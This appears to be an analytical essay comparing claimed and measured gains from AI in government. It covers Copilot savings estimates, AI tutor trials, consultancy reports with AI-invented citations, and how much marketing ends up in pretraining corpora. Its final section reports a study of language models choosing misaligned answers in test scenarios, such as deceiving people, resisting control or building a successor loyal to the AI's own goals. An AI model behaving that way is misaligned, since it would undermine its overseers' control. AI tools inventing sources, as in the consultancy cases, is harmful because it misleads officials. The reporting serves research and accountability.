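An analyst can use the Tony Blair Institute's method to turn minutes into money:

$$V = W \times \frac{m}{D}$$

$W$ is again the pay bill, $m$ is the minutes saved per day, and $D$ is the length of the working day. In *Effective government workforce planning is key*, the National Audit Office (NAO), which checks government spending for Parliament, puts UK public-sector staff costs at £260 billion for 6.2 million people. A 37-hour week is 444 minutes a day, so 26 minutes is 5.9% of the day, about a third of the share that the Tony Blair Institute assumed AI could save.

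Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except the last, which converts the saving in the fourth row into cash before deducting the cost of the licences.

| Assumption added | Annual value |
|---|---|
| All public employees save 26 minutes a day | £15.2bn |
| Only 40% of the pay bill goes to people with suitable desk jobs | £6.1bn |
| 80% of those people use the tool | £4.9bn |
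| Half of the saving they report is real | £2.4bn |
| Everyone in a desk job has a licence, which costs the equivalent of 13 minutes a week | £1.8bn |
| The government turns 17% of the real saving into cash, then pays for the licences | −£0.2bn |

The 80% comes from the cross-government trial, and the 17% is the government's cost-reduction share for the civil service. The licence cost is the Australian Treasury's estimate, which may not fit British pay and prices. The 40% and the half are guesses.

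The last two rows cover the same tool and the same staff, but in one the public gains £1.8 billion worth of staff time, and in the other the Treasury is £200 million worse off. Both calculations are legitimate. An official who wants better services might reasonably buy Copilot because of the first figure, but should not promise the Treasury those savings.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If users saved the full 26 minutes, the net value would be about £4.3 billion, with a small cash gain of around £0.2 billion. A tool that saved two hours a day would exceed all of these figures, and these calculations don't show that such a tool is impossible.

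### What the government's accounts show

HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) has the best available figures on the savings departments say they have made. Departments reported £9.2 billion of efficiencies for the year, of which £366 million, or 4%, came under "technology and digital transformation". The examples include £26 million from the tax authority's cuts to IT licences, hosting and old systems, and £24 million from improvements to online benefits services that reduced phone calls. None of the examples is about an AI assistant.

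The £366 million is less than 1% of the £45 billion a year that ministers had talked about, though the £45 billion was a long-term estimate for the whole public sector and included non-cash benefits. AI may also have contributed to savings in other categories, such as "policy and service redesign", the largest, which covers redesigned digital services. The departments supplied the savings figures, and the NAO did not independently audit them.

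The National Audit Office (NAO) advised public bodies in its May 2026 guide not to assume that productivity gains from AI would become savings for the whole organisation, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*. One reason is that many offices don't know what their work cost before they adopted AI. The NAO's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity* reports that some departments know the total cost of a service but not which cumbersome processes make it expensive.

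In October 2026 the National Audit Office examined innovation at the Department for Work and Pensions, including the use of AI to keep child maintenance payments flowing and to produce training materials. Its report, *DWP's approach to innovation*, found "indications of positive impact" on customer service and productivity, which is encouraging but some way short of a measured saving. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were harsher about the £45 billion projection, which they listed under "hype". They thought such projections confuse and demoralise civil servants and lead them to expect rewards for over-optimism rather than honesty.

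### Has the gap narrowed with newer tools?

The Department for Work and Pensions' 2026 evaluation tested Copilot as it was in 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved so much since then that a current assistant would probably do far better on the Excel and PowerPoint tasks. But no government appears to have published a controlled trial of AI agents that measures what a department produces, so there is very little evidence on whether the measured benefits now match the promised ones.

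Justice Transcribe is the most informative recent case. It records probation officers' meetings and writes summaries, and the Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service developed it themselves. The ministry reported that an early pilot cut note-taking time by 75%. In June 2026 the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, promised savings of "thousands of days" of staff time (Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026)).

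Use of Justice Transcribe has grown quickly. Staff had summarised more than 150,000 meetings with it by 12 February 2026 and more than 1.2 million by 29 July, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) and its August edition. The software records these counts, so they are far more reliable than survey results, and probation officers are unlikely to keep using a tool at that rate if it wastes their time.

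The estimate of hours saved is less reliable. Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised* reports that the ministry assumes each summary saves about 10 minutes, and calls this an illustration that ignores differences in meeting length and summary quality. The ministry nevertheless told Parliament that 800,000 meetings represented around 130,000 hours saved. The 10-minute assumption is consistent with the pilot's 75% saving if a note used to take about 13 minutes, which seems plausible.

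The National Audit Office (NAO) chose the tool as the first in a series of examples for other public bodies, according to its *Productivity improvement*. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the NAO estimated the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year. That equals about 280 full-time officers. At 10 minutes saved per meeting, usage in June and July would give about 430,000 hours a year, so the two estimates may well share that assumption. If officers save only five minutes after checking the summary, both estimates would halve.

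One officer in the pilot described a day with ten appointments when, for the first time, they finished all their notes before leaving at 8pm, which left the next morning free for other tasks. The tool clearly worked for that officer, but the gain would not show up in the ministry's pay bill.

The ministry could have tested the 10-minute figure by first giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of its probation offices and comparing how long officers in each half spent on notes. It has mostly lost that chance because so many staff already use the tool.

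### Three trials of AI tutors

None of the government evaluations of Copilot above was a randomised trial. Three teams reported randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026, and their results conflicted. A company that sells a tutor published the best result, so who runs a trial may affect what it finds.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Google's own Gemini tutor. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations over eight weeks of teacher-led sessions, which Google DeepMind equated to more than a year of typical progress. That gain would move an average pupil ahead of about 60% of the comparison group. Stronger pupils gained most.

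*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied classes taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Comparing sections of the same course, it found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to put an average student behind about 64% of the others.

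The seller's trial had the best result, but three studies are too few to show whether that was due to bias or luck. A company can choose a favourable setting, train the teachers well and decide which trials to publicise. Yet even if it made no difference who ran the trials, the seller's would have the best result one time in three. The differences between the trials make the comparison harder still.

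The pupils in Sierra Leone used the tutor with a teacher in charge, while those in Tennessee could ignore it and mostly did. If a tutor raises the scores of pupils who use it by 0.26 standard deviations but only one in ten uses it, the average gain across the school is 0.026, which a trial could easily miss. The Tennessee result may therefore reflect how the schools used the tutor more than how well it teaches.

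Google DeepMind measured maths scores, whereas Liu and colleagues measured final grades, which can also depend on homework and on how an instructor marks. University students might have used the tutor to avoid the hard thinking that a final exam requires, or instructors might have changed their teaching knowing a tutor was available. The trials also used different products, in countries where pupils have very different alternatives to them.

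A fair test of the sponsor's influence would use the same tutor and the same final exam in every school. The company would run the trial in a randomly chosen half of the schools, and an independent team would run it in the rest. If the company's schools did better, officials would want to know why. The company might have trained teachers better, which would be a reason to buy the training along with the tutor, or it might have chosen which pupils to count in a way that flattered its results, which would be a reason to distrust its next study.

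## What happens when consultants write their advice with AI?

Officials who can't run their own trial of an AI tool often pay a consultancy to review the evidence for them. Consultancies now use AI for some of that reading. A language model that doesn't know a source may invent one, with a plausible title and real people's names, an error researchers call a hallucination. Since 2025, readers have found invented sources in several reports that governments paid for and in one free report about what AI can do.

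### Four Deloitte reports

The first case came from Australia, where the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a 237-page report on welfare compliance, published in July 2025. A researcher noticed that Deloitte had cited academic papers that don't exist and made up a quotation from a federal court judgment, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed in the new version that it had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. It wrote that the changes "in no way impact or affect" the findings. In October it refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the fee, according to *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report* (News Wire, 2026).

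Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province short of nurses and doctors, paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page health staffing plan. In November 2025 the Independent, a local news outlet, found that some of the papers cited in the plan did not exist. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author with six other people, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte also used invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. Deloitte Canada said that it "firmly stands behind" its recommendations, that it was making a small number of corrections, and that it had used AI only to support some of the citations, not to write the report.

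Nobody outside the government seems likely to test that reply soon. In August 2026 a watchdog said it could not investigate Deloitte (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). Internal emails showed that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to the Independent's investigation. The government had published the report, so both it and Deloitte had a reason to play down the report's faults.

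Wellington City Council in New Zealand paid Deloitte NZ$435,000 to review its staffing. Deloitte concluded in November 2025 that the council had 330 more staff than it needed. Council papers later listed serious mistakes in the review. Deloitte had counted every employee at a full-time salary, which overstated the pay bill by NZ$21.5 million, and had assumed that any job with "project" in its title duplicated another one. It had also counted employees and vacant posts as though they were separate people, and used three-year-old staffing figures from a lobby group, the Taxpayers' Union, instead of the council's own.

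It is much less clear whether AI caused any of this. The mayor, Andrew Little, said that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, but did not say which ones. Deloitte said it uses AI tools "where appropriate", that a person must sign off the analysis, and that it was satisfied with the conclusions. News Wire, which used AI to write its story, reported that nobody had found an invented source in the report. An analyst could have made all of the known mistakes without AI. Deloitte had also recommended that the council use more AI, and a union leader complained that the firm had assumed productivity gains of up to 50% without doing the work to support them.

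The most recent case is a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities in Perth, for which Western Australia's government paid Deloitte A$166,000. Deloitte did disclose in this report that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise and proofread. In October 2026 a Reddit user, and then other critics, pointed out invented references. Deloitte called them minor errors, and the government told it to correct the report. Guardian Australia then checked the appendix and found that Deloitte had given the total of two costs as A$399 million when they add up to A$659 million. *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government has asked for a quick refund, but has also passed on an assurance that the errors don't change the modelling or the findings.

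### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG's *Total Experience* (October 2025) could mislead officials about AI itself, whereas a mistake in a staffing review can mislead them about staffing. KPMG published it free of charge as thought leadership on how organisations use AI agents to serve customers.

The evidence in KPMG's report comes from a survey and a set of short case studies. In the survey, customers in 16 countries and regions rated 2,684 brands in 80,594 interviews. The public sector came last, 9.4% below the average, and was the only sector whose score fell. The case studies describe organisations that, by KPMG's account, were already using AI or preparing to. All 45 of the report's references are attached to the case studies. The back of the report lists a KPMG contact for each country.

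Four organisations in KPMG's case studies, two of them British public bodies, disputed what it had written about them. KPMG wrote that Transport for London was using AI agents to predict and manage congestion, and that NHS Greater Manchester was using AI to triage patients, automate referrals and predict who would be readmitted to hospital. It also described agents at the bank UBS that worked on investment advice and compliance, and agents at Swiss Federal Railways that planned and booked journeys.

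The Financial Times asked all four organisations whether this was true. In its story, republished as Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, UBS called the claims "factually incorrect", the railway called them "not accurate" and TfL called them "misleading". A spokesperson for NHS Greater Manchester said the claim "doesn't really align" with the press release KPMG had apparently relied on, which was about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer. KPMG took the report down in June 2026 and began to review how it had come to publish it. The firm said it expected staff to check content and verify independent sources when they use AI.

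GPTZero had found the problem and alerted others to it. The company sells software that detects AI-written text and false references, so discoveries like this are good for its business. But its *Chasing the Hallucinations* lists a verdict on each of the 45 references, so anyone can check its work. GPTZero judged whether each reference was accurate and, separately, whether the source supported what KPMG had written. The table combines both sets of verdicts.

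| Reference | Source supports the claim | Source supports part of it | Source doesn't support it | Nobody could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Real source with a wrong title, author or date (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague to trace (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Only five of the 45 references were accurate, but that count is a poor measure of how misleading the report was. Eleven of the garbled references still lead to a source that supports the claim. For example, the report gives the wrong title for a survey done for Salesforce, but the survey exists and supports the claim. Someone defending KPMG could fairly call those formatting errors.

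The references to real sources are more worrying. KPMG's source for the UBS claim was a magazine article about the bank's use of a Microsoft AI platform. The article exists under the title KPMG gave, so an official who looked it up would have found it and might have stopped there. But it describes nothing that behaves like an agent, and UBS says the claim is wrong. Catching this kind of error requires reading the source as well as checking that it exists.

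In 12 of the 14 cases where the source didn't support the claim, the claim was about AI agents and GPTZero found none in the source. The source for agents at the Japanese railway company JR East was a 2019 press release about joining a transport alliance, which doesn't mention AI. The source for the Dutch telecoms company KPN does mention "agents", but they are human. KPMG credited its TfL source to TfL, although a blogger in Surrey wrote it, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* (2026).

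Human carelessness would not so consistently add AI agents to places that had none. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI tool to find examples of agents in each country and that the tool produced examples whether or not it had found any. This explains the pattern well but remains a guess. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the tool and the extent of its use as unconfirmed.

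KPMG wrote that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, but its own survey of chief executives, published the same month, put a very similar measure at 71%. This discrepancy would understate interest in AI rather than exaggerate it, and GPTZero accepts that there may be an innocent explanation.

### Why an invented example from a peer matters

To believe a forecast that AI agents will manage city traffic, an official has to trust the forecaster. A claim that Transport for London already uses agents this way is much more persuasive, because a single real example proves that something is possible. A transport official in another city might have thought there was a one in five chance that agents could do this job. If the London example were true, that official should be nearly certain that they could do it at least sometimes. Reliability and cost would still be open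 questions, but officials would now be discussing how to use agents instead of whether they could do the job.

An invented example has the same effect as a real one until somebody checks it. It can also persuade people who are right to be cautious. Some of the Canadian officials Madan and Ashok interviewed in 2022 thought copying other governments had little influence, because hardly any had AI working at scale. Someone who read the false claim that Greater Manchester's health service already let agents help to triage patients would have lost that reason for waiting. A clinical safety team that asked for more tests might have looked timid next to a neighbour that actually had a lung cancer tool, not triage agents.

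KPMG also sells what the examples recommend. Its UK page on AI agents has a section called "Why you should adopt Agentic AI now", where it promises productivity gains of "up to 98%". On a page about its customer research, KPMG tells public bodies that the NHS, the Home Office and the tax authority offer examples of AI "leading the way". None of this suggests that anyone at KPMG knew the case studies were false. But a reviewer who expects agents to be widely used, and whose firm would like them to be, is unlikely to be suspicious of a draft full of them.

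The report's survey may have made the case studies more convincing. CXM World's *KPMG's Customer Experience Excellence Report Highlights Global CX Trends* introduced the report as a "deep dive" based on more than 80,000 interviews. Those interviews covered how customers rated brands and provided no evidence about what TfL's software did. In January 2026, *Modernising the Contact Center for Always On CX* (Wilkinson, 2026) presented KPMG's findings as guidance for people who run call centres. GPTZero found the report's claims in a major Czech newspaper and in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The report was available for about eight months, and KPMG can't withdraw the copies.

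An official who planned a project in late 2025 believing that London had already done the hard part would unknowingly have been the first to attempt it, probably with too little time and money for testing. Agents are far better now than they were in October 2025, so a vendor who offers one for managing congestion today may well be able to deliver it, but that doesn't make the examples accurate.

Officials can check this more easily than most commercial claims. A county can't see inside a vendor's model, but it can phone another public body and ask what system it uses, how long it has used it and how often the system goes wrong. The Financial Times checked it just by asking the four organisations. NHS managers and transport planners often know someone at the other organisation, and public bodies seldom compete for customers.

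### Do the conclusions still stand?

Deloitte gave a similar answer in Australia and in the other cases, saying that its conclusions stood despite the errors. That can be true, and one way to test it is to remove the false source and see whether the conclusion still follows from the remaining evidence.

KPMG's brand rankings came from the interviews, so problems with the 45 references would not affect them. But its statement that Britain is "at the forefront" of deploying AI agents would no longer be adequately supported. KPMG gave three British case studies, and without TfL and NHS Greater Manchester, only the energy company Octopus remains. GPTZero found that the source supported only part of that case study.

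The Newfoundland report is harder to judge, because Deloitte used some of the invented papers to work out what was cost-effective. A report might, for example, recommend paying nurses C$10,000 to stay another year, citing a study in which ten of every hundred nurses paid the bonus stayed when they would otherwise have left. Paying a hundred nurses would cost C$1 million, or C$100,000 for each of the ten kept. If a replacement costs C$120,000 to recruit, the bonus is worth paying. But if the study doesn't exist, the real number might be five, and each nurse kept would cost C$200,000. The recommendation could still be right, but the province would have no reason to think so without a real study.

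If a firm's staff reached a conclusion first and looked for sources afterwards, the firm can truthfully say that removing a source changes nothing. That answer is not very reassuring, because the client thought it was paying for advice based on research. Deloitte Canada's statement that it used AI to "support" some citations is compatible with this way of working, though it doesn't prove it. Consultancy reports often had weak references before AI drafting, but invented references are harder for readers to notice than missing ones because they make a report look carefully researched.

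Calculation errors can matter more than wrong references. For example, a university merger with hypothetical benefits of A$600 million would return A$1.50 for every dollar if it cost A$399 million, but only 91 cents if it cost A$659 million. The A$399 million may be an error in the appendix that never entered Deloitte's model. Deloitte could settle the question by publishing the model with the correct total.

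Wellington is the only one of these clients known to have redone the calculation itself. The council put the surplus at 284 posts instead of 330, and had not yet tested some of Deloitte's other assumptions. Its result still supported the broad conclusion that the council was overstaffed, at least for the time being, but not the number people had been quoting in the argument over job cuts. The council's papers described the assumptions behind the 330 figure as "inherently flawed", while Deloitte remained satisfied with its conclusions. In the other cases, governments and readers have mainly had the firm's word that its findings were unaffected.

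An invented reference is also a reason to doubt the rest of a report, because it shows that nobody opened the source. In Western Australia, the false references came to light before the wrong total did. But the Wellington case shows that a report with no invented sources can still count the same job twice.

Looking up KPMG's 45 references at five minutes each would take less than four hours. Reading the sources closely enough to notice that KPN's agents were people might take two days. Either would be a small part of the cost of a report like this, so expense is unlikely to explain the failure. KPMG and Deloitte both pointed to rules that require a human to check the work. Such rules help only if that person opens the sources, and it is easy to skim a fluent draft and approve it instead.

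### How common is this?

Nobody knows how common faults are in advice that consultants write with AI, because the known cases are only the ones that somebody checked. A researcher, a local news outlet, a council and a Reddit user exposed the faults in Deloitte's reports. GPTZero found faults in KPMG's reports through an automated search for false citations, and EY withdrew a study of loyalty schemes in May 2026 after a similar investigation. Stanciuc reports that PwC has had similar problems. GPTZero has since investigated Accenture's publications.

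Four cases aren't enough to conclude that Deloitte is more careless than its rivals. It does a lot of government work, so it has more reports that could contain errors, and after the Australian refund people had a reason to check its references more closely. A firm that writes mostly confidential advice could have a much worse record without anyone outside finding out.

An auditor could estimate how often consultancy reports contain invented sources by checking every reference in 200 reports drawn at random from those that governments have published. If ten contained an invented source, the true share among published reports would probably be between about 3% and 9%. The auditor would need to repeat the check every year or so because AI tools are changing. Deloitte and KPMG completed at least four of the five reports described here in 2025, and a current model with web access could probably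 spot most of KPMG's mismatches in minutes. Better tools may make invented references rarer, or they may produce drafts so plausible that even fewer people check them.

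## How much of the text that trains AI models is marketing?

GPTZero found KPMG's claims about AI agents in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. A chatbot can pick up such claims by searching the web, or it may have learned them from its pretraining corpus, the very large body of text from which a language model first learns. A search usually leaves a link that an official can follow, but a claim learned in pretraining comes without a source. The risk of a chatbot repeating marketing without a source depends partly on how much marketing the corpus contains.

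### From web crawl to training text

Most developers start with Common Crawl, a foundation that has regularly collected public web pages since 2008 and publishes them in a free archive. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers at Nvidia, the chipmaker, gather sources, clean them, remove duplicates, select the better documents, and decide how often the model will see each source. Web pages made up 70% of Nvidia's collection of about two trillion tokens. Most of the rest was books, news, scientific papers, conversations, translations and computer code.

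Cleaning removes most crawled web pages. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) started with 248.4 billion pages from 101 Common Crawl snapshots. Removing exact copies left 91.7 billion, removing near-copies left 70.5 billion, and keeping only English left 34.8 billion. Dropping obvious junk, such as pages with fewer than 50 words or many repeated phrases, left 23.6 billion, or 9.5% of the original pages.

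Removing duplicates matters for marketing because a company may send the same press release to hundreds of websites. To find near-copies, developers compare the sets of short word sequences on two pages, $A$ and $B$:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Hojel and colleagues aimed to treat two pages as copies if $J$, the number of word sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both, was at least 0.7. If a press release contains 400 sequences and a website reprints it in full with 100 more of its own, $J$ is 400/500, or 0.8, and only one of the two pages stays in the corpus. If a trade magazine rewrites half of the release, the two pages might each have 400 sequences and share 200. $J$ is then 200/600, or 0.33, and both pages stay, so the corpus contains the same claim twice, apparently from two sources.

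A quality filter then scores the pages and keeps only the better ones. Researchers built FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter, by having a language model rate pages for educational value and training a smaller program to imitate the ratings. Another filter, DCLM-fasttext, scores a page by how closely it resembles a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Neither checks whether a page is true, so a fluent guide that gives a wrong figure for time savings could score very well. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) explains that "quality" in such filters means predicted usefulness for training, which is only a stand-in for a model's later test scores.

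The last step is mixing. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model in unusual detail, describes how the model's developers mixed a pool of eight trillion tokens of web text. They sorted the pool into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, and took more from some of the resulting 480 piles than from others. Because they sorted pages by topic and not by format, a software company's article about hospital records and a university's article on the same subject could land in the same pile.

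### Adding up the marketing formats

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted pages by format. They cleaned a sample of Common Crawl down to 200 billion tokens and assigned each page to one of 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial or product page. A large language model labelled about 100,000 pages, and they used most of these to train a much smaller program, which labelled the rest of the corpus. They also ran each of the two quality filters on the corpus and kept the 30 billion tokens it scored highest.

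Four of the formats consist largely of organisations promoting themselves or their products. The table gives their combined share, which Wettig and colleagues did not calculate.

| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' news and press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
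| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Total | 18.8% | 8.6% | 5.1% |

By this measure, a little under a fifth of the cleaned text is marketing, and both filters cut that share by more than half. FineWeb-Edu reduces the share of product pages by nearly two-thirds but that of press releases by only about a quarter. DCLM-fasttext removes most of the press releases but lets through more spam.

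The total includes some pages that aren't selling anything. Universities, government agencies and charities also publish "about" pages and press releases, and Wettig and colleagues counted university course descriptions as product pages. The total also leaves out commercial writing in other formats. Lists such as "ten best AI tools for councils" are a separate format that makes up 3.1% of the corpus. Personal blogs, some of them written by consultants, make up 22.9%. If half of the organisations' news and "about" pages are non-commercial, the total falls to about 16%. If half of the lists and a tenth of the personal blogs are commercial, it rises again to about 20%. These fractions are guesses, but they suggest that the two errors could roughly cancel out.

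The labels also add some error. When the large model was confident about a page's format, the small program gave the same label 92% of the time, but only about 80% of the time for the hardest format.

Thought leadership is harder to count because a consultancy's free report on AI in government isn't a product page or an advertisement. The small program might well classify it as a "knowledge article", a category for neutral writing from reputable sources. FineWeb-Edu raises the share of knowledge articles from 3.6% to 15.2%, so a filter that removes an advertisement for a chatbot could make a report recommending chatbots more prominent. Nobody appears to have checked how these filters score consultancy reports.

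Other studies categorize web text differently, and their figures can't be converted into a comparable total. Parmar and colleagues found that homepages, news articles and blogs made up more than 65% of crawled documents. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that advertisements, lifestyle news, and entertainment and sports news made up most of the web text its developers sampled, and that they reduced the share of advertising before training. The amount of marketing also depends on where the pages come from. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) found considerably more promotional text in a general crawl of British websites than in a collection of pages that Reddit users had voted for.

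All of these figures come from research projects and open models. Parmar and colleagues noted in 2024 that most leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did not reveal how they turned raw sources into training text. A year later, Hojel and colleagues wrote that even companies that let anyone download their models rarely say what was in the training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the leading companies filter more strictly than the open projects or use more books and journals, either of which would lower the share of marketing.

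### The share among pages about AI in government

For an official who asks a chatbot about benefit letters, the share of marketing among training pages about AI in government is more useful to know than the share in all training text. Sellers have an unusually strong reason to write such pages.

If $p$ is the share of marketing in the whole corpus, and a marketing page is $r$ times as likely as any other page to be about AI in government, then the share of marketing among the pages on that subject is

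$$s = \frac{rp}{rp + (1 - p)}$$

The table applies this to the three totals. It assumes that a filter cuts marketing equally in every subject.

| How much likelier a marketing page is to cover the subject | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 times | 41% | 22% | 14% |
| 10 times | 70% | 48% | 35% |

A corpus with only 5% marketing overall could therefore still get a third of its text on this subject from sellers. Nobody knows the real value of $r$, and it could be below 1, because governments, auditors, academics and journalists write a lot about AI in government, while most marketing is about other things, such as shoes and hotels.

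Wettig and colleagues compared formats with topics and found that the two were almost independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that one determines the other. But the 24 topics are too broad to show whether marketing is spread fairly evenly over subjects, and none of them covers AI or government. A page on AI in a tax office could fall under "politics", which also includes protests, or under "finance and business", which also includes credit cards. A small subject within a broad topic could consist almost entirely of sales text without affecting the overall figure.

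The corpus is also old. According to Hojel and colleagues, the collection that Wettig and colleagues sampled ends in late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. It therefore contains almost nothing about generative AI in government and none of the marketing of the past four years.

There appears to be no published count of how much AI training text is marketing about AI in government. *Essential-Web v1.0* would be a good place to start, because Hojel and colleagues labelled each of its 23.6 billion pages by subject and by type of page. But its subject labels, like the three-digit numbers on library shelves, are probably too broad to isolate that subject. The collection also stops in 2024, before most of the marketing of AI agents.

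A researcher could get an answer with a few weeks of work. They would search a recent web crawl for pages that discuss both AI and public services, and draw 1,000 of them at random. Two people would read each page and record who wrote it, whether that organisation earns more when governments adopt AI, and where the main claims came from. The source of the claims matters because government pages can repeat sales language, as GSA's announcement did when it called ChatGPT "best-in-class". If half of the sample were sales text, the share among all such pages in the crawl would probably be between 47% and 53%.

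The researcher would then run the same pages through the quality filters and see which ones passed. Repeating the process for a subject where companies have less to sell, such as flood warnings, would show whether AI is unusual.

### AI-written marketing

Marketing has become much easier to write since 2022. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 537,413 corporate press releases with a statistical method that estimates how much of a collection AI has written or substantially changed. On the distribution service Newswire, the estimated share rose from 2–3%, which the method wrongly reports even for older human text, to about 24% at the end of 2023, and it stayed there until the data ended in September 2024. The estimated share for science and technology releases on two other services reached just under 17%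 by late 2023.

Liang and colleagues suggested that companies willing to use AI might already have been doing so by then, or that newer models had become harder to detect. More recent evidence favours the second explanation, at least in part. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for mostly machine-written websites, using a free detector that had worked well on sites they built in 2025. The detector missed all 67 new sites they built in September 2026 with the latest version of one popular website builder.

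Even so, He and Govindan classed 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written, a figure they treat as a minimum. In their full Common Crawl sample, which goes back to 2020, 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, such as selling a service or showing advertisements, compared with 59.9% of other sites. By these figures, sites with a financial incentive were about two and a half times as likely to be mostly machine-written as sites without one. Many belonged to small businesses such as plumbers and clinics, and He and Govindan did not count how many sold AI.

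Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two detectors on about five million pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They estimated that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses but only 5.8% on .gov addresses, which American government bodies use. It was highest on sites that few others link to, which include most small-business sites.

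None of these studies measures how much sales text AI has produced, because a .com address doesn't make a page marketing and an AI-edited page may be accurate. But AI makes marketing text easier to produce, which could weaken two of the steps that reduce marketing in training data. A vendor can have a model write fifty versions of one success story for fifty websites, and if the wording differs enough, removing near-copies won't catch them. A filter that favours text resembling GPT-4's conversations may also score AI-written marketing higher than a salesperson's own prose. DCLM-fasttext cut marketing most in the corpus from 2022, before chatbots wrote much of it.

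### Whether the amount matters

A language model doesn't necessarily adopt the claims that appear most often in its training text. The most relevant experiment, in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), is about AI behaviour, not AI products. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, changing only how much text about AI systems each was trained on. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, which is small by current standards.

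The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios and asked what an AI assistant would do. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it faithful to either the developers' goals or the assistant's own. Each scenario had one acceptable answer and one "misaligned" answer, in which the AI deceives people, resists control or pursues power.

The researchers trained four models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on an ordinary web corpus. For the second, they removed pages flagged by a list of AI-related terms, which made up 9.3% of the main corpus, and filled the gap with repeated pages. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% specially written documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. These documents matched 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would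 spread to them.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned answers, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related pages removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% extra about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% extra about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers then trained the models to follow instructions and hold conversations, including through preference optimisation, in which a model learns which of two answers is judged better. This reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus.

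If sales text works the same way, the 18.8% and 5.1% figures matter less than they seem to, because 1% of a corpus can be enough when it all covers one subject and takes the same view of it. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well. After conversation training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on far fewer of them at the very end. A developer who adds a late batch of business documents may therefore influence a model more than the size of the batch suggests.

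But 1% of this corpus is a lot of text. The main corpus alone got five billion extra tokens, with about 2,800 documents of each kind for every matched scenario. Real marketing is far less focused. A vendor of letter-drafting software won't have 2,800 web pages about couples who separate halfway through a claim, though a general message, such as that AI saves officials time, could easily appear on that many.

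Models don't necessarily repeat the text they are trained on. The documents about badly behaved AI raised misaligned answers by only six points and had no effect on the other scenarios. After conversation training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of brochures might become better at recognising one.

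The experiment also measured how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, which is different from its estimate of a product's error rate. A model might learn from a brochure that the tool is 95% accurate, or only that vendors tend to say so. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, so some of the differences between their models could be due to chance, and they don't know whether the effect would be as strong in a model hundreds of times larger.

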